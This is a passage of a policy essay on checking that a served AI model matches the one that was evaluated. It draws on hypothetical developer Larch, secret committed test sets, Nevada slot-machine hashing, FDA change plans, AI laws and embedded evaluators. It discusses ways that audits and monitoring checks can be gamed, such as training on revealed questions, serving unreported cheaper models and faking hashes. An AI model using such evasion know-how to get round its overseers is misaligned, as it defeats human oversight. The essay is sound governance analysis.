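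A person or a program also has to read 10,000 medical conversations. If the hospital includes only patients who consent, its sample may leave out the people with the most sensitive problems. It could instead run the grader in an enclave that releases only the count and the flagged cases. Clinicians would still read those cases, so patients should know about the arrangement beforehand.

### A test set that neither side can change

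Larch shouldn't see the test questions before it finalizes the model, and the auditor shouldn't be able to make the questions harder or easier after seeing the model. Both conditions hold if Larch commits to the model and the auditor commits to the questions before either reveals anything.

Suppose the auditor writes 9,000 questions, each with a rubric, which is enough for three audits. It adds a random salt to every question, hashes the results into a Merkle tree and publishes the root in a transparency log, along with the grading program and the pass rule. Larch then logs the hash of Tern's weights and settings. Once both entries are public, a random source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery, picks 3,000 question numbers. An enclave runs those questions on the committed model, so Larch doesn't see them during the test.

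Afterward, the auditor reveals the 3,000 questions with their salts. For each one, 14 neighboring hashes prove that it belonged to the original set. The auditor can't quietly drop a question that Tern answered well, because everyone knows which numbers came up. The salts keep the other 6,000 questions secret.

Rhodes and Singer already freeze and hash their test prompts so that every model gets the same ones, but they release the prompts publicly. A secret set requires more trust in the auditor, because a hash doesn't show whether the questions are good, and the auditor could leak them to Larch. Readers can judge the quality of the questions once the auditor reveals the ones it has used, but a leak would be hard to prove.

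Revealed questions soon become training material. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the leading models well, and they list contamination (test questions turning up in training data) as a further reason to distrust high scores. This objection applies only to a registered specification's questions, not its rule. Training Tern never to recommend an excessive dose achieves the specification's purpose, but if Larch trains Tern on 3,000 known questions, the score no longer shows how Tern handles other ones.

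The unused questions can help tell these apart. At the next audit, the auditor can run the new version of Tern on the 3,000 old questions and on 3,000 fresh ones from the same set. Both groups were chosen by lottery, so they should be equally difficult on average. If Tern does much better on the old questions, it has probably learned those questions specifically.

### Vague rules and rare disasters

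A developer could avoid all of this by promising very little. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate adherence could lead companies to make their specifications vaguer, or to leave out behavior they expect to find difficult. No cryptographic method can prevent that. For example, a specification that says only "Tern takes care with medication" is too vague for an audit to find a violation.

Outsiders can at least expose vagueness. Rhodes and Singer's share of testable rules is a rough measure of it, and if that share fell from 68 to 40 percent after a revision, customers could ask why. Each registered clause should also state what a grader would have to observe to call it broken. The developer can keep clauses without such a statement in the document as guidance, but shouldn't count them as commitments.

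Businesses that deploy a general model may be better placed than its developer to write the detailed rules. Chan points out that they have stronger incentives and more expertise to describe behavior in their own field. The hospital knows which doses are dangerous and which patients are at risk, so it could write twenty precise rules for Tern. Larch could agree to a failure rate for each rule and keep its own specification general.

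Precise rules don't make sampling any better at finding very rare failures, such as lethal advice. OpenAI acknowledges that some edge cases appear only at scale, and no affordable test before release will find all of them.

Such failures need separate limits, so that good results elsewhere can't offset them. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose this for deployed systems in general. They set a maximum probability for each kind of critical failure and treat severe harm as a budget that an operator must not exceed, whatever the savings. But a developer could not verify a maximum of one in a million by sampling, because that would take about three million conversations without a failure.

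For lethal advice, Larch could register what it will do if Tern gives such advice, instead of how often Tern will give it. An automatic screen would examine every conversation and send suspicious ones to a clinician within the hour. After a single confirmed case, Larch would have to notify the hospital the same day and stop Tern from answering questions about doses until Larch had found the cause. An outsider would need only one incident to check whether Larch kept this promise, and wouldn't have to estimate a probability.

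## What do rules require when an approved system changes, and who checks?

If Tern gives a patient lethal advice, Larch will have to change the model, and the repaired version will no longer be the one that Larch tested. Regulators of many products face the same problem. If they forbid changes after approval, known faults stay in service, but if they allow changes freely, the product in use soon differs from the one they approved. Nevada's gambling regulator approves each significant change before it reaches a casino. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future changes along with the product. AI laws mostly leave developers to decide whether a change matters.

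### Checking slot machines

A modern slot machine is a computer, often running Windows or Unix. In *Empowering Regulators with GAT*, Toms (2023), who works for the gambling equipment testing laboratory GLI, recounts that criminals learned to alter the software and steal from casinos without the manufacturer, the casino or the regulator noticing. When GLI certifies a program, it hashes the compiled code. An inspector can later hash the program on the casino floor and compare the two values. Gambling regulators therefore already use artifact binding routinely.

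The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require a gaming machine to check its programs against the approved versions whenever it restarts or someone opens its door. The machine must not run a program that fails the check. Where games run from a central server, the server must check its programs at least once every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days. Administrator access to the server requires at least two people. The server also records who changed a program, when and why. The *Gaming Device Control Programs* document from Ontario's regulator, the AGCO, requires machines to display the name, version and hash (or a simpler checksum) of their critical software.

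Traditionally, an inspector shuts a machine down, removes the storage medium and hashes it on separate equipment. A newer protocol, the Game Authentication Terminal (GAT), lets the inspector plug in a laptop and have the machine hash its own software. An inspector can start the process on a row of machines and collect the results later.

Some regulators have asked Toms whether a hacker could program a machine to return the correct hash. He replies that the hashing code is part of the software that inspectors verified before installation. This assumes what the check is supposed to establish, because a hacker who has replaced the game may have replaced the hashing code too. His better answer is that inspectors can still remove the software and check it by hand, and he describes GAT as a complement to that method.

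Nevada's machines must also support a keyed hash, which is calculated using a number called the key. If the inspector chooses a new key each time, an altered machine can't pass by returning a stored answer. It could still pass by hashing a saved copy of the approved program, so inspectors need to open some cabinets.

The keyed hash also helps with a weakness in SHA-1, the old hash function that Nevada's on-demand checks use. In 2017, researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A thief can't use their technique to match a program that already exists, but a dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare an honest program and a crooked one with the same hash, and submit only the honest one. Their keyed hashes would almost certainly differ, provided the inspector chose the key after the manufacturer had written both programs.

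### Changing an approved machine

Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026), a manufacturer needs written approval before it modifies a machine. This covers any change to the programs that determine wins and losses. New artwork or sound usually doesn't count, unless players need it to understand the game. If the Board's chair decides that a modified machine differs too much from the original, the manufacturer must apply for approval of it as a new machine. For related equipment, the Board's *Associated Equipment Submission Instructions* list a laboratory's certification report and a document of SHA-1 hashes among the items to submit for a modification.

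The regulation has a sensible exception for emergencies. If a change is needed to stop cheating or a malfunction, the chair can approve it orally, and the manufacturer then has 15 days to apply in writing. A manufacturer that learns that an approved machine no longer meets the standards must tell the Board within three business days. An AI regulator could easily copy both rules. Larch could then block a dangerous kind of answer on the day it discovered the problem and file its evidence afterward.

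Hashing isn't enough for games of skill, because the payout depends partly on the players, so Nevada also checks how these games behave. Every 10,000 games, the machine compares the share of bets it has paid back with the share expected from its design. If the two differ by more than 4 percentage points in three checks in a row, the machine must stop until someone resolves the error.

Suppose each game costs a dollar and the payouts have a standard deviation of two dollars. The average payout over 10,000 games then has a standard deviation of 2 cents. If a check fails when the average is off by more than 4 cents, a machine working as designed fails about 4.6 percent of checks. The chance that it fails three in a row is about 0.046³, or 1 in 10,000. A machine that pays back 8 cents too little per game would fail all of its first three checks 93 percent of the time. The hospital's alarm for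 Tern works in much the same way, but it uses violations counted by clinicians instead of payouts.

Approval before every change suits a slot machine because the machine stays close to the version the laboratory tested. In an ordinary game, the program and the payout table fix the odds, whatever the player does. The machine may not connect directly to the internet, and the Nevada Gaming Control Board forbids it to adjust itself based on the share of players' money it has kept. An inspector can also check the machine in person by connecting a cable.

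Larch keeps its servers in its own building, each of Tern's answers depends on what a patient has written, and Larch may need to adjust a filter several times in one week. If Larch had to wait for written approval each time, patients would keep receiving answers that it knew were dangerous. Nevada's daily check of server-run games would be easier to apply. Larch's servers could hash Tern's weights, prompt and filters every day and log the values, ideally with secure hardware to attest to them. The regulator would learn that something had changed, but not whether the change made Tern less safe.

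### Approving medical AI's changes in advance

A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This discourages the retraining that improves AI software. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4* has allowed a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. If the FDA approves the plan, later changes that follow it need no new submission.

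FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts that a plan for AI software should contain. The manufacturer should list the specific changes it intends to make, describe the data, retraining, tests, pass criteria and release method for each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The current version, from August 2025, keeps these three parts. Unlike the statute, the guidance isn't binding.

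| Often suitable for a plan | Usually needs a new submission |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy | A new intended use |
| Accepting images from another make of scanner | Most changes to the conditions or patients the device is for |
| Adapting the device to a subgroup of patients it already covers | A significant change outside the plan, or one that departs from the plan's methods |
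| Running on an updated operating system | A change to the plan itself |

The plan should commit the manufacturer to recording any failed test and withholding the update. However, the manufacturer may test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable if a server crashed, but a manufacturer could also use it to repeat a test until it passed. A complete record of the attempts would let an inspector tell which had happened.

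FDA also recommends that public documents summarize the planned changes, the tests and the performance each update must reach. Such a plan is therefore close to a pre-registration, and the regulator holds the full version from the start. Journals, by contrast, often had no protocol to compare with the paper, or did not make the comparison.

### An update to a lung scanner's software

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra et al., 2026) describes an update that the company IMVARIA made under such a plan. Its product, Fibresolve, analyzes chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when those details are missing.

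For the main comparison, the plan, set in advance, required version 2 to be less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, with allowance for chance. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected the disease in 44.6 percent of the patients who had it, compared with 41.0 percent for version 1. It correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0 percent of the others, compared with 86.6 percent for version 1. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in detection ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so version 2 passed easily, although the improvement may be due to chance.

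The test's reused patients and ten-point margin would matter more over a series of updates. IMVARIA already knew how version 1 had performed on these 300 patients. Reusing them made the comparison more precise, but a company that used them for every new version would gradually tailor its product to them. The margin is also wide for a device that detects 41 percent of cases. If each version only had to come within ten points of the last, detection could fall to just over 11 percent after three updates without any version failing its comparison.

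IMVARIA's plan prevents this by also requiring evidence that each version detects more than 30 percent of cases. FDA recommends a more general safeguard, comparing every update with the original device as well as the latest version. Similarly, the statute requires a competitor that seeks clearance because its device resembles an existing one to compare its device with the version from before any changes under the plan. Larch could adopt this rule at no cost by always comparing a new Tern with the snapshot in the original system card.

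Plans are still unusual. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. One reason may be that a manufacturer has to predict what it will want to change. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. Larch could write such a plan for the hospital's version of Tern, covering changes such as four-bit weights and better Portuguese, but it could hardly write one for the next release of a general chatbot, in which thousands of behaviors change at once.

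The FDA also relies heavily on the manufacturer, which runs the tests and keeps the records for inspectors. The agency reviews the plan but doesn't intend to re-review each change that follows it. The plan establishes which changes are acceptable, but someone still has to confirm that the company followed it.

### What AI laws require

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar mechanism for high-risk systems, such as many medical devices. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change to the system's intended purpose, or a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on medical AI in Europe, reports that the cost of reassessment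 often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. The reform it discusses would add American-style plans to the rules for medical devices, but those plans would also cover only foreseeable changes.

Large general-purpose models fall under different rules. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's most serious risks. They must update the report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. If that is because of a deliberate change to the model, they must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

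California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer first decides whether a change qualifies. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European disclosure rules apply mainly to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Californian rules mainly to those above 10²⁶. A smaller model could give the same dangerous advice about opioids without being covered by either set of rules.

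Abraham and Bucknall criticize current frameworks for using words such as "material" and "substantial" without tying them to measurable behavior. The European Commission's guidelines set a numerical threshold, but it measures computing power and applies mainly to further training. Editing a system prompt involves no training, so the edit that made Grok talk about "white genocide" would have fallen far below such a threshold.

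These four texts require assessments, reports and updates, but none requires a developer to prove that the system it serves is the one it evaluated. The authorities largely have to trust that the assessments and reports apply to the live service.

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that lets officials examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In June, the Commerce Department had also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on July 1. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone checks that the model a company releases is the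 one officials tested.

None of the three major AI proposals before Congress in early December had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Approval before release can't by itself address later changes to the model. An evaluator inside the company could compare the approved model with the one in service, if the law gave them that task and access to the servers.

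### Which changes should count?

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace "material change" with three triggers, each of which creates a different duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Responses to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set threshold | Update the documentation |
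| Component | A change to a prompt, filter, retrieval system, router, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | Disclose the change within a fixed time |

The drift trigger would catch changes that matter to customers even if the model is no less capable or safe. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023. The main reason was that the model had begun putting formatting marks around its code. Software that ran the code without removing the marks would have stopped working, though a person could delete them in seconds.

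The component trigger would require Larch to disclose the new router it added to Tern in June, whatever the router's effect. The list of components doesn't include rounding the weights, so Larch would have to disclose that June change only if it moved the test results far enough. The omission looks like an oversight, since Abraham and Bucknall treat undisclosed rounding as a problem. A regulator could add rounding to the list in one line.

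The component trigger is the most useful because nobody has to measure anything to know that it applies, whereas a developer has to test a model to learn whether the capability trigger requires testing. A sensible rule would require a short test after any component change, and the full evaluation if the result is poor. A short test can't detect much, though. If Tern's refusal rate fell from 96 to 94 percent, it would give 50 percent more dangerous answers, but Larch would need to put about 1,900 questions to each version to have an 80 percent chance of noticing.

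Small losses can also add up. If the threshold is a two-point drop and each of ten updates lowers Tern's refusal rate for dangerous requests by half a point, no single update reaches the threshold, but the rate falls from 96 to 91 percent. Comparing each version with the original snapshot, as the FDA recommends for medical devices, would reveal the decline by the fourth or fifth update.

The main objection to any fixed threshold is that developers will optimize for the reference tests. If regulators check 2,000 known questions about drugs, Larch can train Tern until those answers stay steady while its behavior on other questions drifts. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection and suggest changing the questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set, which they expect to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The component trigger is much less exposed to this problem, because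 a developer can't train a model to conceal that someone has edited the system prompt. The developer could still fail to report the edit, so enforcement depends on who checks for unreported edits.

Developers would probably resist all three triggers, since each adds work and gives auditors more chances to find fault. Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrations for others to negotiate. They point out that aviation and medicine already follow formal rules on changes. But those industries usually deliver a product that an inspector can examine, while a chatbot's users see only its answers.

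### Inspectors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic took a step toward solving this. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

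OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These arrangements could allow checks that are impossible from outside. Someone with an employee's access could look up which snapshot the evaluation team tested and compare its hash with that of the files on the production servers. The same person could read the hidden prompt and the router's rules, which a company may have good reason not to publish. A short public statement that the tested and deployed files matched on a given day would reveal no secrets, so a company could hardly justify redacting it.

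Embedded assessors are less independent than bank examiners. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away, whereas embedded assessors are there because the company agreed to it. An organization that hopes to keep its access may hesitate to publish something damaging. A delay also does more harm here than it would for a general report on safety. If the assessors find in June that the served model differs from the tested one and publish in September, customers will have relied on the wrong test results all summer.

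### Contracts that limit testing

Everyone else has to test from outside, and the terms of service often discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms. Cohere does so explicitly, although it had the highest disclosure score as a percentage of the points available to it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and the wording could plausibly cover benchmarking. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, also prohibits benchmarking.

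Treating both kinds of clause alike is rather strict, since a hospital that tests Tern before letting patients use it isn't building a competitor. Still, a university's lawyers may advise against a study because the wording is unclear, even if the company would never have objected. In July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports. OpenAI is a direct rival, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic.

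Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbor that would protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. But if testers had to give notice before testing, a dishonest provider would know when to serve the genuine model. Notice afterward would avoid that problem. A strict ban on commercial purposes might also exclude evaluation companies and business customers, who have the most experience and the strongest reasons to check.

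Customers can do some of the checking themselves under their own contracts. Chishti and colleagues propose that a business write down the behavior it needs, test each new version against those requirements, and adopt the version only if it passes. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95 percent of its database tests, produce only valid structured output, and have no violations in its security tests. The hospital could do the same with its twenty dosing rules.

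Such a gate works only if the old version remains available while the customer tests the new one. If Larch changes Tern behind the same name, the hospital learns of the change only after it has affected patients, and can then only switch to another model or turn the service off. The hospital should therefore ask for advance notice and a period when both versions are available when it signs the contract. It would also need a firmer basis for its thresholds than intuition, which Chishti and colleagues used to set theirs.

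### What a breach costs

The penalties in these fields differ in kind as well as size.

| Rule | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|
| Nevada's gambling rules | The machine refuses to run the altered program, and the operator faces disciplinary action |
| FDA rules on change plans | The device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop sales |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
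| California's SB 53 | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Nevada penalizes the unapproved change itself. Under Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 463.305* (2020), anyone who operates a machine with a significant modification that regulators have not approved is subject to disciplinary action. An inspector only has to show that two hashes differ. The FDA's rule is nearly as clear. A device that departs from its approved plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded", even if it has harmed no one. California and New York mainly penalize failures to publish, report or follow a stated policy. To punish a silent update, their officials would have to discover it and then argue that it was substantial.

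The chance of discovery can matter more than the size of the fine. Suppose Larch saves $50,000 a month by serving a cheaper Tern without reporting it, and the law allows a single fine of $1 million. If the chance of discovery within the year is 10 percent, the expected fine is $100,000 and the savings are $600,000. If the chance is 90 percent, the expected fine is $900,000, which exceeds the savings. Signed hashes in a public log could raise the chance of discovery that much without a larger fine.

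A large fine also comes late. Volkswagen paid billions of dollars, but only after its cars had been on the road for years. A slot machine with the wrong software stops before the next player can place a bet. For Tern, a partial equivalent would be the attestation check that the hospital's software makes before it sends a question. This check needs no new law, as long as Larch is willing to supply the attestation.
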